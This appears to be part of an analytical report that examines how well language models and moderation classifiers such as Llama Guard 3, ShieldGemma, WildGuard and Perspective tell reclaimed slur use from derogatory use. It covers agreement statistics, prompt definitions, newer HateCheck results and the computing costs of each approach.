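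Chance and Chang tested whether likely replacements handle reclaimed slurs better. They used the 300 posts containing the f-slur, the b-word or the n-word that 21 community members had labelled for Chance and colleagues. They counted a post as reclaimed if most annotators saw pride or insular reclamation in it, and as derogatory otherwise. By this rule, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed.

The nine systems produce different kinds of output, so Chance and Chang converted each one to the same two labels:

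| System | Normal output | Counted as "derogatory" if |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2, WildChat (general models) | Free text | The model answers "derogatory" |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Scores for categories such as hate and harassment | The system answers "derogatory" when prompted |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Probability that a post violates the policy | The probability is above 0.5 |
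| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | "Safe" or "unsafe", with one of 14 hazard categories | The verdict is "unsafe" |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Whether a request to a chatbot is harmful | The verdict is "harmful" |
| Perspective | "Identity attack" score | The score is above 0.7 |

Chance and Chang describe Omni-Moderation as a scoring system, but they also report labels and written reasons from an "integrated configuration" that they don't explain. The answers from this configuration resembled GPT-4o's, so these results may not describe the scores platforms receive from the service.

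Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general models, although ShieldGemma had a higher F1 for reclaimed posts than Gemma 2, the model it is based on. GPT-4o was slightly ahead of Omni-Moderation, and Llama Guard 3 was only 0.01 ahead of Llama 3. Perspective was near the bottom. F1 was generally highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word.

A program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would have an F1 of 2 × 0.59 / (1 + 0.59), or 0.74, because 59% of the posts were reclaimed. ShieldGemma, the best of the moderation systems, reached only 0.64, even after Chance and Chang added an exception for reclaimed language to its policy.

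Llama Guard 3's hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that in-group use of a reclaimed slur does neither. The model still flagged reclaimed uses of the f-slur and the n-word at high rates, almost always as hate.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and had an accuracy of 0.37. Flagging every post would have given an accuracy of 0.41, so WildGuard must have left about a dozen posts unflagged, all of them derogatory. But its developers built it mainly to judge requests to chatbots. A post containing a slur isn't a request, and a derogatory use of a slur isn't the same thing as a harmful request. The result is good evidence that platforms shouldn't use WildGuard this way on social media posts, but, as Chance and Chang acknowledge, it isn't evidence that WildGuard fails at its intended job.

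### Agreement beyond chance

Chance and Chang also report Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model labels half of the posts "reclaimed" and agrees with the annotators on 60% of all posts. The annotators labeled 59% of the posts "reclaimed", so if the model's labels were unrelated to theirs, the two would agree on "reclaimed" for 0.59 × 0.5 of the posts and on "derogatory" for 0.41 × 0.5, or 50% in total. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.20. A program that always answers "reclaimed" agrees with the annotators on 59% of the posts, which is the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa is zero.

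Across all 300 posts, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word alone, every system except Llama 3 had a negative kappa, and Llama 3 reached only 0.04. Chance and Chang describe agreement as close to chance and often below it. With only 100 posts per slur, however, kappa has a standard error of about 0.1, so a value slightly below zero is compatible with random answers.

The labels limit how high kappa can go. When Chance and colleagues combined the two kinds of reclamation into one label, as the audit does, alpha was still very low. The Spearman–Brown formula again gives a rough estimate of how closely the average votes of two panels of the same size would correlate. The square root of that value estimates the highest correlation any model could achieve with one panel's votes, even if it knew the community's average opinion of every post.

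| | f-slur | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Alpha, reclaimed or not | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Estimated correlation between two panels | 0.39 | 0.71 | About 0 |
| Estimated limit for a model | 0.62 | 0.84 | About 0 |

Kappa is usually close to a correlation when the model and the annotators use each label about equally often. Majority voting probably makes the real limits lower, as with MultiPRIDE.

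For the n-word, a second panel of Black annotators might have agreed with these labels no better than the models did. The audit therefore can't show that models understand reclaimed uses of the n-word worse than those of other slurs, although Chance and Chang emphasise this comparison. Their case is stronger for the f-slur. The estimated limit on agreement was high enough for a good model to do better, but agreement was low for every model and negative for some.

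Some of the disagreement also comes from how the question was asked. Annotators judged reclamation on the assumption that the author was in-group, but the basic prompt for the models didn't include this assumption. "Derogatory" and "reclaimed" also aren't opposites. When Chance and colleagues asked separately about derogatory use, 58.5% of the answers were yes, while 59% of posts were labelled reclaimed. If the labels were opposites, these shares should add up to about 100%. A model could therefore agree with most annotators that a post is derogatory and still be marked wrong.

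The audit's "derogatory" class also includes posts in which annotators saw neither kind of reclamation because the word meant a cigarette or a dog. Both answers available to the models would be wrong for such a post.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

Chance and Chang then tried a longer prompt with the general models and Omni-Moderation. In it, they defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory", explained eight contexts in which people use slurs, and told the model to assume an in-group author. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 (from 0.11 to 0.27), but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with the longer prompt, exceeded the 59% accuracy of always giving the same answer.

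With two labels, every changed answer either corrects an error or creates one. If a new prompt changes 20 of 100 answers and 12 of the changes are right, accuracy rises by four percentage points. More than half of Gemma 2's changes were right for each slur, but most of the changes by Llama 3 and WildChat were wrong.

Definitions also had mixed effects on recognising context, such as quotation, sarcasm or counter-speech. Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 25% to 41% overall but fell from 41% to 23% for the b-word. WildChat's accuracy fell from 28% to 5% because it used only three of the eight contexts; random guessing would give 12.5%. People also agreed poorly on context, so small differences between the models mean little.

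The models' written explanations changed more consistently. With the short prompt, they mentioned emojis, hashtags or affectionate language. With the longer prompt, they repeated words from its definitions, including "camaraderie" and "low opinion", whichever label the model gave. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. The word counts show that the explanations became more alike, but not that the models relied less on the posts, since a person who had just read the definitions might also repeat their wording.

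The experiment can't show whether the definitions caused the improvements, because the longer prompt also added the assumption about the author. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 may have improved only because they were now answering the same question as the annotators. A third prompt with the assumption but no definitions would separate the two effects.

Telling a model who is speaking also has risks. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) gave models jokes and the races of the speaker and listener. For the same jokes about Chinese people, the models judged the speaker malicious 73.1% of the time when a white person was talking to a Black person and 44.3% when the roles were reversed, even though the jokes targeted neither person's race. A model that relies on identity in this way might excuse a real attack because the author belongs to the targeted group.

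Chance and Chang also argue that platforms can correct a system only if its policy is in the prompt. They ran Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard with one set of instructions each, because the form of these models' output doesn't change with the prompt. They therefore didn't test whether a different policy would have changed Llama Guard 3's verdicts.

### Did ShieldGemma's scores fall uniformly?

ShieldGemma improved the most. Its usual hate speech policy mentions racial slurs, and when Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this a uniform shift that made the model more lenient without helping it tell the two uses apart.

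The fall was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, but the new sentence may still have affected all posts equally, because a change in probability depends on where the probability starts. Let s be the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No", and suppose the new sentence lowers s by 0.54 for every post. A post with a probability of 0.60 would then fall by 0.13 to 0.47, while a post at 0.90 would fall by only 0.06 to 0.84. If reclaimed posts mostly started near 0.60 and derogatory ones near 0.90, this uniform change in s would produce the published averages.

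The results for each slur are harder to explain this way:

| Average change in probability | Reclaimed | Derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| b-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| f-slur (estimate) | −0.22 | About 0 |
| All posts | −0.13 | −0.06 |

The estimates for the f-slur come from the other rows, assuming each slur contributed about the same number of posts to each class. The true numbers could be quite different, but the fall was probably larger for reclaimed posts than for derogatory ones. The new sentence may therefore have worked roughly as intended for the f-slur.

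For the n-word, the two falls are almost equal, as Chance and Chang's explanation predicts. But they would also be almost equal if the labels were close to random, because both classes would contain the same mixture of posts. The labels' alpha of −0.03 makes this a real possibility, so the correction may be less uniform than it looks.

Chance and Chang are right that the higher F1 doesn't prove ShieldGemma got better at telling reclaimed uses from hateful ones. Most of the posts were reclaimed uses, and ShieldGemma had flagged too many of them, so flagging fewer posts would by itself raise F1. They could test whether the added sentence did more than that by comparing the new policy with the old policy run at a higher threshold, the same check as for a retrained classifier.

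### What newer models do

The general models in the audit date from 2024, and language models have improved a lot since then. No one appears to have published a comparable test of how the strongest models of late 2026 handle reclaimed slurs. The closest evidence comes from cheaper models and HateCheck.

Older language models did poorly on HateCheck. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three of them using prompts with different definitions of hate speech. On average, Llama 3 wrongly flagged 71% of the sentences with reclaimed slurs, close to the 72% that Perspective flagged in 2020. Flan-T5 flagged 48%. Mistral flagged less than 24%, but it missed 39% of the attacks that used slurs. All three models wrongly flagged more than three quarters of the quotations that condemn hate.

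In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four current models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They asked the models only whether each text was hateful, without defining the term or giving any information about the text's author. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones, was between 95% and 97%.

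Large language models make far fewer errors on text that quotes hate speech to condemn it. MiniMax, which Wang and Song single out for this kind of error, flagged 27 of 173 such examples as hateful (16%), while the two BERT classifiers in the original study flagged about 70%.

At least one of the models still has trouble with reclaimed slurs. GLM wrongly flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people, eight of which contained reclaimed slurs. HateCheck has 19 sentences with the reclaimed form of the n-word, so GLM apparently flagged 42% of them, compared with about 5% of the other harmless sentences about Black people. In 2020, Perspective flagged all 19. Wang and Song don't give each model's error rate on reclaimed slurs. Harmless sentences about gay people that were wrongly flagged also often contained slurs that were reclaimed or had another meaning.

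The models now also miss some plain attacks. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful on the grounds that the remark was personal, but it flagged the same sentence about trans people. Across the hateful templates, Hy4 missed sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. This reduced Hy4's gap for women only to 6.7 points, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of the explanations it generated mentioned that immigrants weren't on the list. A written exception for reclaimed slurs might therefore strongly affect how such a model classifies them, but perhaps also make it miss attacks that resemble reclaimed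 uses. The experiment didn't test this because it left out the sentences with reclaimed slurs.

The new models may have been trained on HateCheck's sentences. Ordinary posts are also harder because so few of them are hateful. Only 0.29% of the random tweets that Tonneau and colleagues tested with GPT-5.1 were hateful under Twitter's own policy. Suppose a model finds 90% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among 100,000 tweets, it would flag 261 hateful and 1,994 non-hateful ones, for a precision of 12%. GPT-5.1 also had high recall and very low precision, but the study does not report separate results for reclaimed slurs.

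### Is the larger model worth the cost?

MultiPRIDE allows a direct comparison with BERT on reclaimed slurs. The Claude 4.5 Haiku system that came first in English was the only large language model to win any of the five subtasks. The same team also entered the system in Italian and Spanish, and the results that Ferrando and colleagues publish make it possible to count its errors:

| Language | Reclaimed posts found, Claude | Others labelled reclaimed, Claude | Reclaimed posts found, BERT baseline | Others labelled reclaimed, BERT baseline |
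|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22 of 59 | 45 | 26 of 59 | 107 |
| Spanish | 80 of 88 | 116 | 70 of 88 | 104 |
| Italian | 96 of 139 | 54 | 95 of 139 | 7 |

In English, Claude did better than BERT only because it mislabelled fewer non-reclaimed posts as reclaimed. In Italian, it found one more reclaimed post than BERT but mislabelled 47 more non-reclaimed ones. The team gave Claude a database of reclaimed terms that covered Spanish and English but not Italian. BERT had also trained on reclaimed Italian posts, many with distinctive spellings. When such examples are available, a small fine-tuned classifier can do better than a much larger model that hasn't learned from them.

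Ferrando and colleagues conclude that language models with public weights are still unreliable for this task. The competition is weak evidence for that, because few entries used such models, and one of those models was a version of Qwen with only 0.5 billion weights, far smaller than many current models. It scored 0.62 in Italian and 0.49 in both Spanish and English.

Running a large language model takes much more computation than running BERT. A language model performs roughly two calculations per weight for each token it reads. For a post of 50 tokens, BERT, with its 110 million weights, needs about 11 billion calculations. A model with 8 billion weights that also reads a 300-token policy needs about 5.6 trillion, or about 500 times as many. If the platform stores the results for the policy and reuses them, the ratio falls to about 70. Writing out a reason for each verdict requires more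 calculations.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the site. Suppose a model costs 10 cents per million tokens. A forum with 10,000 posts a day would pay 35 cents a day, less than it cost to have one training post labelled three times in Rahman and colleagues' study. A service that handled Perspective's 500 million requests a day would pay $17,500 a day. Human review is far more expensive than either model. Tonneau and colleagues assume that a moderator earns $20 an hour and reviews 100 tweets an hour, so three reviews of one tweet would cost 60 cents.

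A large platform could use a small classifier first and send only the posts it scores highly to a language model. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, the best conventional classifiers placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of their scores. If the first stage passed on 3% of posts, the two stages together would need about 16 times as many calculations as BERT alone, compared with 500 times if the language model processed every post. Reclaimed slurs that the small classifier mistakes for attacks would reach the second stage, where a better model or a person could clear them. But attacks outside the top 3% would not reach the second stage, so the platform would have to set that percentage according to how much hate it was willing to miss.
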